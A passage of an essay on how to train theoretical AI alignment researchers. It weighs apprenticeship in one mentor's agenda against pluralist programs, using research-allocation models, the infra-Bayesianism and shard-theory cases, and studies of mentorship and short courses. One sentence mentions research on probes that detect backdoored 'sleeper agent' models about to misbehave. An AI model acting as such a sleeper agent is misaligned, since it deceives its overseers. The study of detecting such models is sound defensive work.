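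Suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−0.5n)) and B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−0.5n)). A is twice as likely to succeed as B with the same number of people, and each extra person helps less than the one before. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing.

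| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.641 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.679 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.682 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.674 |

With six people on A and four on B, A succeeds with probability 0.57 and B with probability 0.26, so both fail with probability 0.43 × 0.74 ≈ 0.32. If nine people were already on A, a tenth would raise its chance of success by only about 0.003, but the same person working alone on B would give B a 0.12 chance.

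Kitcher also argued that scientists who want fame may divide themselves between approaches better than scientists who only want the truth. Suppose the people on a successful approach share a prize equally. With six people on A and four on B, someone on B can expect 0.26/4 = 0.065 of a prize, but could expect 0.58/7 = 0.083 by moving to A. If one person moves, the three left on B can each expect 0.078. Moving would reduce that to 0.074, so they stay. The resulting split of seven and three is almost the best one.

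Trainees in alignment have little to gain from this kind of competition, because their stipends usually depend on getting into a program, not on picking the approach that eventually works. The split therefore depends heavily on which mentors organizers choose and which programs funders pay for.

The calculation doesn't require the four people on B to have invented B. A program could send six trainees to one mentor and four to another and get the whole benefit. So Kitcher's argument supports spreading people over several agendas, as MATS says it does, but it doesn't show that anyone should train without an agenda.

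The case for pluralist training has to rest on B not existing yet, and inventing it takes work. Suppose the first two people on B spend all their time setting it up, and B has at most a 10% chance of success because newcomers thought of it. Its chance with n people is then 0.1(1 − e^(−0.5(n − 2))) for n of two or more. The best split is seven people on A and three on B, which gives an overall chance of 0.598, practically the same as putting everyone on A.

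But 0.6 is a very generous figure for existing approaches if Shimi is right that none of them looks sufficient. If A could never have more than a 6% chance, putting all ten people on it would give 0.060, while putting three on A and seven on the new direction would give 0.134. The model can't settle the dispute because the answer depends on how promising the existing agendas are, which is what the two sides disagree about.

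The approaches also have to fail for different reasons. If B could work only when A did too, the six-and-four split would give 0.57, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Two agendas can use very different mathematics and still depend on the same assumption about what a dangerous AI would be like.

### How soon to give up on a direction

The researchers in Kitcher's model know their chances of success in advance. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who have to learn which of two methods is better from their own and their colleagues' results. Groups in which everybody saw every result agreed sooner, but they also settled on the worse method more often. A few unlucky early results could persuade everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have changed their minds.

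Zollman's example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right.

Suppose an old method works half the time, a new one works 60% of the time, and researchers drop the new one if its first three trials fail. They will drop it 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If two teams try the new method separately and compare results only afterwards, both will drop it 0.4% of the time. In Zollman's simulations, stubbornness could also protect a method, since people who start out strongly convinced keep going after bad results. But groups that were both very stubborn and poorly connected did badly because they took too long to agree. Zollman calls the diversity transient because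 it has to end at some point.

This result supports apprenticeship more than it supports Refine. Kosoy's group has kept working on infra-Bayesianism through years when few people could follow it. At Refine, one mentor helped five people decide which ideas to drop, often within weeks, so a blind spot of his could have led all five to drop the same kind of idea. But apprenticeship can also keep an agenda going too long, because a mentor who invented a framework has a strong incentive to explain away bad results, and her trainees may not know enough about the alternatives to object.

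Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how far the result extends in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. In easier problems, groups that share everything do just as well and finish sooner.

Theoretical alignment is a small field with very little evidence, so it may well fall in the range where Zollman's result holds. But researchers in his model run trials and can see whether they succeeded, while nobody can run a trial of a definition of an agent's boundary. After three disappointing years, a theorist can't easily tell whether the agenda is wrong or just difficult.

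### Which skill AI makes cheaper first

AI systems may soon change what the field is short of. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

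AI is also speeding up experimental research. Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability researchers at MATS, thinks AI already makes his fellows much faster, according to a secondhand account on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

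This suggests that carrying out a well-defined task will lose value before choosing one does. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 to choose and frame the question and 80 to answer it. If AI makes the second part ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, 71% of them spent choosing and framing the question. Adding someone who can only do the second part would then hardly speed up the project, but adding someone who frames questions faster still would.

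The opposite could also happen. If working out a direction takes almost no effort, researchers could try all of them and lose only an afternoon on a bad choice. But they would still need some way to recognize the direction that worked. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranks research by how easily people can check it. Work that improves a clear measurement is easiest, ordinary experimental science is in the middle, and conceptual research is hardest, because people can judge it only by thinking about it.

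A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that even experimental work depends on conceptual work. Some experiments probably don't measure what their authors think they do, and identifying them takes the kind of thinking that is hard to check.

A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions are the right ones. An AI could have proved Marek's result about independent checkers immediately, but he would still have had to notice himself that average miss rates were the wrong thing to measure.

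AI could help with this kind of judgment too, but people will have trouble knowing when to trust it. In 2026, Lermen asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, whether it is better to align AI by shaping the character a model takes on or by giving it the right goals. After explaining and criticizing both strategies over several rounds, the model chose character. It acknowledged that it was such a character itself, which it called "a confound I can't fully escape". A mentor who invented a framework has a similar conflict of interest, but her trainees can compare her with mentors who have different frameworks.

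For training, this means practice at proving lemmas from a mentor's list will probably lose value fairly soon, unless it also teaches people to see which lemmas matter. It may do so, since Kosoy's trainees learn why a definition fails partly by trying to prove things with it. Someone who has never done this may not notice when a machine's proof rests on a bad definition. Programs that teach people to find research directions face a related problem, because AI can produce hundreds of plausible directions in a day. Of the skills Shimi taught, finding flaws in ideas would then be more valuable than generating them.

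### If there is little time left

In autumn 2026, Lermen counted three big jumps in AI capabilities over the previous six months, including the model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics. He found it hard to imagine four more years of such progress before things got out of control. If he is right, a trainee who starts looking for a new agenda now will probably find it too late. Infra-Bayesianism, an established agenda, took more than five years to get an orderly introduction. Leventov gave short timelines as one reason for having few approaches, and some of Shimi's doubts about Refine also came from a lack of time.

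This is a serious argument against Refine, but it also applies to much of theoretical alignment. Kosoy's and Wentworth's agendas are both years old and far from finished. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years should probably recommend neither kind of training and prefer work on the systems companies are building now.

AI tools weaken the argument for people who expect a little more time. Suppose a new agenda takes two years to find and six to work out, while an existing one needs six more years of work. If AI makes working out an agenda ten times faster, the new one takes 2.6 years in total and the existing one about seven months. With two years left, only the existing agenda can be finished. With three years left, both can, and the new one is worth trying if it is more likely to be right.

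Some forecasters expect very capable AI systems to do most alignment research within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If they are right, a new agenda would only have to be ready in time for those systems to work on it, and a trainee's most useful contribution might be a precise question.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, challenges this forecast's assumption that more capable AI will speed up alignment research as fast as it increases the danger. The paper attributes the difficulty to structural barriers that greater intelligence doesn't remove. If so, theorists can't count on machines to finish their agendas, and the time it takes to train people still matters.

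## Does learning one framework first narrow what a researcher can see?

For a newcomer who has time for only one period of training, it matters a lot whether those first months fix her view of the problem. Shimi thought they would, but he named no one this had happened to. MATS has since produced a few cases that allow a rough check, and people who study scientific careers have asked whether protégés do better by staying with a mentor's topics or by leaving them.

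### A trainee who reviewed his mentor's theory

David Matolcsi spent about three and a half months in Kosoy's first MATS cohort. On 28 February 2023 he published two long posts about what he had learned. *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* gives his opinions, and he wrote it for himself as he was half a year earlier, when he was wondering whether to apply to Kosoy. The technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, covers what can be proved about an agent in an environment it has no model of, which was the main question the theory was meant to answer. Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees so far were "pretty weak", though he found it plausible that the theory was a step in the right direction.

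Matolcsi's argument starts with an ordinary learner. Each round, it takes either a sensible action, with a loss of 0, or a pointless one, with a loss of 1, and then sees a 0 or a 1. All its hypotheses are bandits, in which the observation depends only on that round's action. The learner follows an absurd policy. It takes the pointless action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the sensible one when the pattern breaks.

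If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten rounds, and the learner loses an average of 2 points to the habit over its lifetime. The learner is excellent by the usual standard of low regret, but if the observations happen to alternate, it loses a point every round forever.

Adding alternation to the list of hypotheses leaves the same problem for other sequences. The learner could have the same habit for a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (a number not divisible by any square above 1, such as 6 or 10) and a 0 everywhere else. No machine with a fixed number of states produces that sequence, so a learner whose hypotheses are all such machines would never expect it.

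An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst, but it can still have the habit. Each of its hypotheses is a law that limits what an imagined opponent, Murphy, can do, and Murphy does as much harm as the law allows. Suppose that seeing a 1 now costs the agent 3 points and that no law restrains Murphy. He sends a 1 every round, because alternating to trigger the habit would cost the agent only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 points a round. The habit makes no difference to the worst case, so low regret under this hypothesis doesn't rule it out. In a real environment that alternates, the agent still wastes a point every round.

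The theory handles the square-free sequence better. Suppose one of the agent's laws is that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0 and the rest are open. The law is only a rough description of the sequence, since two-thirds of positions are open but only about 61% of numbers are square-free. If Murphy sent a 1 at every open position, the agent would lose 2 points a round. If he sent 1s only at the square-free positions, he would trigger the habit and the agent would lose 0.61 × 3 + 1 ≈ 2.8. He would prefer to trigger the habit, so an agent that has learned to do well under this law can't have the habit. A rough law was enough here, and as Matolcsi understood it, the main hope for infra-Bayesian learning is that a manageable set of rough laws will be enough for any environment an agent is likely to meet.

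Matolcsi doubted that the set of laws an agent needs would be manageable. He illustrated the problem with an agent that knows hot stoves burn and otherwise expects the worst. When it rains, the agent isn't surprised. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburned hand, so an opponent doing his worst would not have allowed both. The agent has no plan for such a world, so it might as well touch the stove. Matolcsi called the story somewhat unfair, because a law that accounted for most of the good luck would save the agent's hand. But the agent would then need laws about sunshine and coins as well as stoves.

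The best repair he had heard of was to add laws that cap the average harm done by everything unrelated to the stove, but he couldn't find a workable way to define the average. If it covers a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually break every such law. If it covers the agent's whole life, the law has to mention how long the agent lives, and learning breaks down. For example, to test a law that a stove burns you for half your life and then turns things to gold, you would have to spend half your life touching hot stoves.

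He also found that an idealized Bayesian does better than its critics might expect on the kind of example that motivates infra-Bayesianism. In Kosoy's endless sequence of bits, the even bits follow a simple rule and the odd ones can be arbitrarily complicated. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian predictor that considers every computable sequence and favors the simple ones, learns such a rule. It was an open question whether it would still do so if the even bits were slightly noisy. Matolcsi thought a pattern so obvious to a human shouldn't require a hard theorem, so he still saw a point in looking for a theory that makes it easy.

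Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn, so it isn't as paranoid as the stove story suggests. For example, one of its laws might cap the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, and the agent can learn that law and plan accordingly. Solomonoff induction isn't a real alternative, because no computer can run it.

Answering readers' questions, Matolcsi agreed with Kosoy that an agent may reasonably refuse both sides of a bet, and that nobody can be a full Bayesian about the real world. But he suspected that infra-Bayesian laws would need to be almost as unfeasibly detailed as a Bayesian's hypotheses. By his account, Kosoy hoped for approximations that a computer could run, and guessed that viewing real AI systems as approximate infra-Bayesians would teach us something about them, but Matolcsi was "pretty doubtful". Nobody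 has settled the mathematical question of how detailed the laws must be.

In April 2023 he raised another objection to infra-Bayesianism itself. An infra-Bayesian agent that cares about which computations the universe runs can't rule out that quarks are running computations nobody can detect. Preparing for the worst, it assumes that these computations already contain endless torture and no ice cream. Preventing one more torture then makes no difference to it, but providing an ice cream does. Such an agent can want good things to happen but can't want to prevent bad ones, a restriction that Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. Marcus Ogren apparently thought the problem worth fixing. LessWrong's index of the subject lists his April 2025 post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which, as its title suggests, develops a version of infra-Bayesian physicalism without the principle.

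So after a few months of working in one framework, an apprentice had serious objections to it. Kosoy sent later applicants to the review that set them out. Matolcsi could also explain the theory in terms other than its inventors'. He won 75% of the prize money that Wentworth and others had put up for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism, about $1,100 of $1,480. Wentworth said Matolcsi's explanation was the only introduction he had seen that differed much from the original in its concepts and language.

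A passage of the technical post about the alternating habit gives Shimi's side some support too. Matolcsi felt that the example was contrived and wondered why training would ever produce an agent with that flaw. He noted that another line of work, on selection theorems, studies which kinds of agent training tends to produce, and said he would need to look into it. Then he put the question aside because "this is not our agenda", which was to find provable guarantees. He could still see the other question, but the framework determined which one he worked on.

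Matolcsi has since written about global coordination, infinite ethics, and what probabilities are and where a Bayesian's priors come from. The last topic is close to the question infra-Bayesianism starts from. He may have kept working on his mentor Kosoy's question after rejecting her answer, as Shimi would predict, or he may have applied to work with her because he already cared about it.

Matolcsi's case is also an easy one to notice. A trainee whose view had narrowed probably wouldn't know it, and would be unlikely to write a review saying so. Researchers can also criticize the agenda without an apprenticeship in it. Steve Byrnes, whose very different approach is based on neuroscience, published a long assessment of Kosoy's views in 2021, before her stream existed.

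### When the mentor moves on

In the winter of 2022–23, Alex Turner led a MATS stream called Team Shard. He and Quintin Pope had recently proposed shard theory, the idea that training with rewards gives a system many separate drives, each active in certain situations, rather than a single goal of getting reward. Turner's scholars did more experimental work than Kosoy's, but they too started from one mentor's framework.

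*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a small neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which is roughly what shard theory predicts. They also recorded the network's internal activity with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted the difference while the network was running, it mostly ignored the cheese.

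Two months later, much of the same team tried a similar method on a language model. They subtracted the model's activity on the word "Hate" from its activity on "Love", added the difference while the model was writing, and got more affectionate text. By late 2024, Turner and a newer group of scholars were working on gradient routing, a way to control which part of a network learns what during training.

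The first scholars looked inside the maze network because of shard theory, but they didn't stay with the theory for long. Monte MacDiarmid, who worked on the maze and the language model, was later the first author of *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) at Anthropic. The paper's method compares a model's internal activity on contrasting statements to detect when the model is about to misbehave. It resembles the comparisons he had made with Turner but doesn't depend on shard theory, so he seems to have kept the technique after leaving the theory.

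This doesn't show that scholars can outgrow a mentor's view, because Turner's own interests moved in the same direction at about the same time, and his scholars may have followed him. A better test would be a mentor who kept to one theory while the scholars drifted away, and Kosoy's stream comes closer to that. Experiments also push people out of a framework in a way that definitions don't. The maze network could have behaved in a way that surprised everyone, but a theorist who adopts an unhelpful definition of an agent can go on proving things about it for years.

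### Losing the habit of play

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, described another way of losing one's own view of things. The main claim of his essay *Please don't throw your mind away* (2023) is that minds want to play, meaning to follow a question because it is interesting, without knowing what use the answer will be. He thinks people who become convinced that AI could kill everyone often stop playing and come to feel that any thought that doesn't reduce the risk is a waste of time. He says other people encourage this feeling, sometimes only with a hint or a raised eyebrow.

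Shimi worried that newcomers would absorb a mentor's picture of the problem. Benson-Tilsen describes newcomers who may have no mentor, but who lose the source of their own questions and then have little choice but to borrow someone else's. If he is right, a generalist mentor is not enough protection. Refine imposed no agenda, but it had public writing days, a three-month limit, and a mentor who helped participants close any idea that seemed irrelevant to alignment. A participant who spent a week on the geometry of soap bubbles because she liked them would still have had to justify it.

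Benson-Tilsen admits that his advice conflicts with the urgency of the problem, and he neither claims to have resolved the conflict nor offers data. His argument will probably convince people who remember having their best ideas while playing, but they may have forgotten how much of their play led nowhere. Play also seems to work best for people who already know a lot. Marek, the invented accountant at Refine, drew on knowledge of auditors to come up with an idea about AI. A 21-year-old student with a year of mathematics has less to draw on, and learning someone else's framework would give her more.

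Following his advice would nevertheless take little time. An apprentice could spend one day a week on questions that her mentor doesn't care about, or 12 of the 60 working days in a twelve-week program. Kosoy would lose a fifth of an apprentice's output, but the apprentice would keep up the habit of asking her own questions.

### Protégés who leave their mentors' topics

Other sciences have larger samples. In *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (2020), Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi used academic family trees to study nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors with similar records and reputations, selected the groups in which one mentor later won a major prize, and compared the protégés these mentors had trained before the prize, when nobody could have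 chosen a mentor because of it.

Protégés of the future winners were two to four times as likely as the matched protégés to win a prize themselves, join the National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their fields. They were also more likely to pioneer their own topics. The most successful protégés studied original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Ma and colleagues took this to mean that good mentors pass on something other than their subject.

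This result doesn't clearly favor either kind of training. Ma's protégés served apprenticeships, usually for years, and those with the best mentors benefited most. But they did best if they then moved to different research topics. On this evidence, a program should worry less about whether a trainee starts in one agenda than about whether she can leave it.

In *Intellectual Synthesis in Mentorship Determines Success in Academic Careers* (2018), Jean Liénard and colleagues analyzed 18,856 researchers, mainly in neuroscience and other biomedical fields, who had worked under one mentor as graduate students and another as postdocs. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more for later success than the graduate one. Researchers also did better if their two mentors had quite different expertise and they combined both kinds in their own work. The pattern held for at least 40 years.

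Ariel Rosenfeld and Oleg Maksimov found something similar in computer science. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with Their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022), they grouped researchers by how soon after graduating they stopped writing papers with their advisors. Those who stopped almost immediately had more citations and scored higher on the usual productivity measures than the others, and those who continued for ten years or more had the shortest careers. Researchers who kept collaborating tended to have more successful advisors, so weak mentors probably don't explain the gap.

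### Why leaving may not be the cause

None of these studies shows that leaving a mentor's topics causes success, because protégés choose whether to leave. Ma's matching makes the comparison between mentors fairer, but it doesn't make protégés who left comparable with those who stayed. Able and confident people are more likely to start their own topic, and they would probably have done well anyway.

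Suppose that 200 of 1,000 protégés are exceptional and have a 10% chance of a major prize, while the other 800 have a 1% chance, and that the choice of topic doesn't affect these chances. Suppose also that 70% of the exceptional protégés leave their mentor's topics, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 380 people leave and win about 16 prizes, or 4.3%, while the 620 who stay win about 12, or 1.9%. The leavers are more than twice as successful only because exceptional protégés are more likely to leave.

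The two-mentor result has the same weakness. A postdoc who gets a place in a laboratory outside her own field has usually impressed somebody there, and a person who can't combine the two subjects may drop out or return to the first one. Liénard's sample also includes only people who finished both stages of training, so it leaves out anyone whose career ended early because the change of field went badly.

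Better evidence comes from an event that the researchers didn't choose, the Nazi government's dismissal of mathematics professors, which suddenly made some German departments much weaker than others. From these dismissals, Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality made a doctoral student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. So strong teachers help, at least in mathematics, the discipline nearest to Kosoy's. But Waldinger didn't test whether students do better by staying on their teachers' topics.

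*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on a different body of earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

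Few of these deaths had anything to do with how promising the subfield was, so selection is much less of a worry here. The study suggests that a dominant figure narrows a subfield mainly by discouraging outsiders. The collaborators didn't seem to be holding back new directions to pursue once the star was gone. An alignment agenda is far smaller than a subfield of biology, and Kosoy has been asking for more people rather than keeping others out. But many outsiders have given up on her mathematics, which may have a similar effect.

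### Months instead of years

All of this evidence about mentors concerns training that lasts for years. A doctorate takes around five years, while a MATS stream takes two or three months. If mentors shape people gradually, a stream should narrow researchers much less than a doctorate does, and should also pass on much less of whatever Ma's prizewinners gave their protégés. But if Shimi is right that newcomers first absorb assumptions about what the problem is, when they have nothing to compare them with, most of the harm could happen in the first few weeks and the benefits would come later.

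The risk of narrowing depends on the order of a researcher's training. Many of Kosoy's trainees already have a doctorate or several years of mathematics, and most PIBBSS fellows come from another discipline. Their alignment mentor is their second mentor, so they are in much the same position as Liénard's postdocs, who did best when their two mentors knew different things. The person most exposed to narrowing comes from an undergraduate degree, works under one mentor on one agenda and then gets a grant to continue with it. By this reasoning, her next placement should be with someone who disagrees with her first mentor. MATS accepts people for a second cohort and has enough streams to make that practical.

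MATS could also find out whether narrowing happens at all by extending its survey. It could ask each scholar to rank the same ten alignment problems by importance on arrival, at the end of the program and two years later. If one mentor's scholars leave with much more similar rankings than they arrived with, and the rankings are still as similar two years later, Shimi was right about that stream. If the rankings converge and then spread out again, the narrowing was temporary.

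## Can research method be taught on its own?

The studies of mentors and protégés suggest that good mentors pass on something besides their subject, but they don't identify what it is. It could be a set of habits, such as asking for examples, listing the ways a plan could fail and turning a hunch into a conjecture. A program could then teach those habits directly, without first teaching newcomers anyone's agenda. Or it could be a kind of judgment that mentors use but can't describe, which newcomers would have to pick up by working beside a mentor on a real problem.

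### Habits for any problem

Wentworth designed his exercises on the assumption that people can learn the habits separately. In *MATS Models*, he says the skills' common theme is keeping track of some extra information while doing something else. In one exercise, trainees estimate how long a program will take before they run it, assuming a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes about two billion steps, so a trainee would guess two seconds. A modern laptop usually finishes much sooner because its processor does many steps at once. The trainee learns this by running the program, without an expert to correct her.

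Mathematicians often advise students to try small cases first, and few habits in theoretical research are as easy to check. Suppose you put points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line so that no three lines cross at the same place, and count the regions inside. Two points give 2 regions, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. This suggests that each new point doubles the number, but six points give 31.

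When points on a circle are joined by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at the same place inside it, one to five points produce 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The pattern suggests 32 regions for six points, but there are only 31. Each line adds one region and each crossing adds another, so the 15 lines and 15 crossings add 30 regions to the original undivided circle. Trying small cases was a good way to start, but seeing that the pattern would break took an understanding of this particular problem.

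Psychologists have studied for over a century whether practice on one kind of problem helps with another. It usually helps a good deal with similar problems and much less with different ones, which is a reason to doubt that a few weeks of general exercises will improve someone's work on every question in alignment. But Wentworth's trainees practiced on alignment questions as well as on parties and supermarket lines, so the problems they went on to research may not have been very different from the ones they practiced on.

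### Lasers that nobody could build from articles

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, argued that skill includes "things that we know but cannot tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observes that people can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he argues that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master learns rules that even the master doesn't know.

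Polanyi thought this required the apprentice to trust the master and imitate him uncritically. If he was right, Shimi's worry about inherited assumptions is hard to avoid, because such an apprentice will pick up the master's mistakes along with his skill.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of knowledge spreads. In 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he interviewed had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken in somebody who had worked at one.

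In a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but then the wire to the top of the laser is too long and the laser won't work. Someone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor on a metal frame, close to the top.

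The people with working lasers didn't fully understand them either. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly into shape, a third used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Part of the problem was secrecy, because the British universities were competing. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Alignment theorists have less reason to hide their methods, and Kosoy has spent years trying to get people to learn hers. Collins thought that purely theoretical work also depends on unstated knowledge. For example, people who solve equations know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, though nobody taught them this as a rule. But he studied experimenters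 because their know-how is easier to see, so his evidence about theorists is much weaker.

His later case involves a kind of judgment that theorists also need. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an extremely long time, with quality factors of up to 400 million. A higher quality factor means that a vibration dies away more slowly. Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

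In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) describes how a group in Glasgow measured a quality factor (Q) above 100 million in sapphire. Some of its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value, but the Glasgow physicists now trusted the Russians enough to keep trying. They succeeded when he returned for another week in June 1999. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

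They had learned some technical tricks, such as hanging the crystal from a very short thread, but their leader thought the main lesson was patience. Before, if several runs in a morning gave the same value, they would have been tempted to accept it, whereas the Russian would go on making tiny changes for days.

The visits totaled only about three weeks, so a short apprenticeship can pass on unstated skill, at least to people who are already experts in the same kind of work. This supports Kosoy's policy of choosing practiced mathematicians and teaching them for a few months. It gives less reason to expect that an undergraduate could learn as quickly.

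These groups were all copying a laser that already worked. Nobody in alignment has a working solution to copy, so a mentor may have no unstated knowledge of how to solve the problem. Kosoy can show an apprentice how to find definitions and prove theorems about them, but it is much harder to tell whether her sense of which theorems matter is also a skill or just an opinion. The inventors of the TEA laser had nobody to copy either, and they succeeded by trial and error while other people told them it couldn't work.

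### What boot camps did for doctoral students

Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, followed 294 life sciences PhD students at 53 American institutions for their first two years. Forty-eight had attended a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a summer bridge program of four to eight weeks. These programs typically teach research design, data analysis or scientific writing, and help students settle into the academic community.

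The students submitted research reports or proposals they had written alone, one from before the doctorate and one from each of the next two years. Two biologists scored each paper without knowing who had written it. They gave up to three points for each of several skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis, designing an experiment and recognizing a study's limitations. The researchers also counted publications and asked students about their confidence and sense of belonging.

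None of the 115 comparisons between students who had attended and students who hadn't showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, two or four comparisons passed the usual threshold, depending on which background factors were adjusted for, and all of these favored students who hadn't attended. Chance alone would produce about six results past that threshold.

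The study could have missed a modest benefit. With groups of 48 and 246, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of two-thirds of the others. It would usually have missed a much smaller one. Students also weren't assigned to boot camps at random, though adjusting for previous research experience didn't change the result.

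Karen Word raised further objections in *When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017). She worked for the Carpentries, which runs two-day workshops on programming and data skills. She pointed out that the 48 students had attended different programs with different goals. If a dozen learned to write better and another dozen learned statistics, averaging all 48 could hide both effects. Doctoral programs may also have taught the same skills within two years to students who had not attended. Most short courses exist because students don't have access to a longer one.

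Her second objection matters a lot for alignment. A biology student who skips a boot camp still gets a doctorate's worth of training, but somebody who misses a place in a theory program may get none. So a theory program could have a much larger benefit than a boot camp. But that benefit might fade sooner, because a trainee whose stipend ends may have nobody to practice with.

The trainees also differed. Feldon's students were beginning their doctorates, while MATS and Refine chose their trainees carefully, and some already had years of research experience. Such people might absorb general advice faster because they can connect it to mistakes they have made, or they might already have the habits and learn little from the exercises. We can't tell from Feldon's data which is more likely.

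### Feeling that training worked

Participants in earlier studies liked the boot camps, and Feldon and colleagues think this is because intensive teaching feels more effective. People generally learn more, however, when they spread their practice over a long period. The researchers cite a study in which first-year university students took the same statistics course over either six months or eight weeks, and the six-month group did better on the tests. Teachers may also misjudge short courses, since one benefit they report is having less teaching to do.

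Word agrees that people are poor judges of their own performance, but she thinks they can report their confidence and daily habits reasonably well. In the Carpentries' long-term survey of 530 people, 77% were more confident with the tools they had learned, and the share using such tools every day had risen by 14.5 percentage points. This is useful evidence for a workshop that aims to get people to start programming, though people who gave up may have been less likely to answer.

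In a theory program, somebody can confidently make conjectures every day without any of them being good, so the enthusiasm of Refine's participants and the gains in taste that MATS scholars reported tell us little about skill. Wentworth knew that people valued doing his workshops even once, but not "whether the workshops install the skills in a lasting way at all". His later online version, with short sessions spread over several weeks, was closer to what the research on practice recommends than the more concentrated training he gave in summer 2022.

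Newer work is more favorable to short training in specific skills. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities* (2025) reports that a data science training program made participants better at it. *The Otolaryngology boot camp* (2022), a review of short courses for ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that they help for up to six months and that any lasting effect is uncertain. Unlike a known surgical procedure, choosing a research direction can't be practiced on a simulator until the trainee gets it right.

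Program length also seems to matter. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact…* (2026) compares students in a two-year program with students in an intensive one-year program. The two-year students had higher ratings for research skills and more publications, though the extra publications are not surprising because they had twice as long to publish. They were no more likely to go to graduate school and felt no more like scientists. The groups differed in rated skills but not in how much they felt like scientists, which is another reason not to use one as a measure of the other.

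Feldon and colleagues suggest another reason why boot camps have had poor results. In earlier studies, students didn't improve much at designing experiments or analyzing data until they could use the existing literature and form testable hypotheses. A boot camp that teaches design first may therefore be wasted on beginners. Rohan's trouble with some of Wentworth's exercises fits this explanation.

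### Who does the teaching

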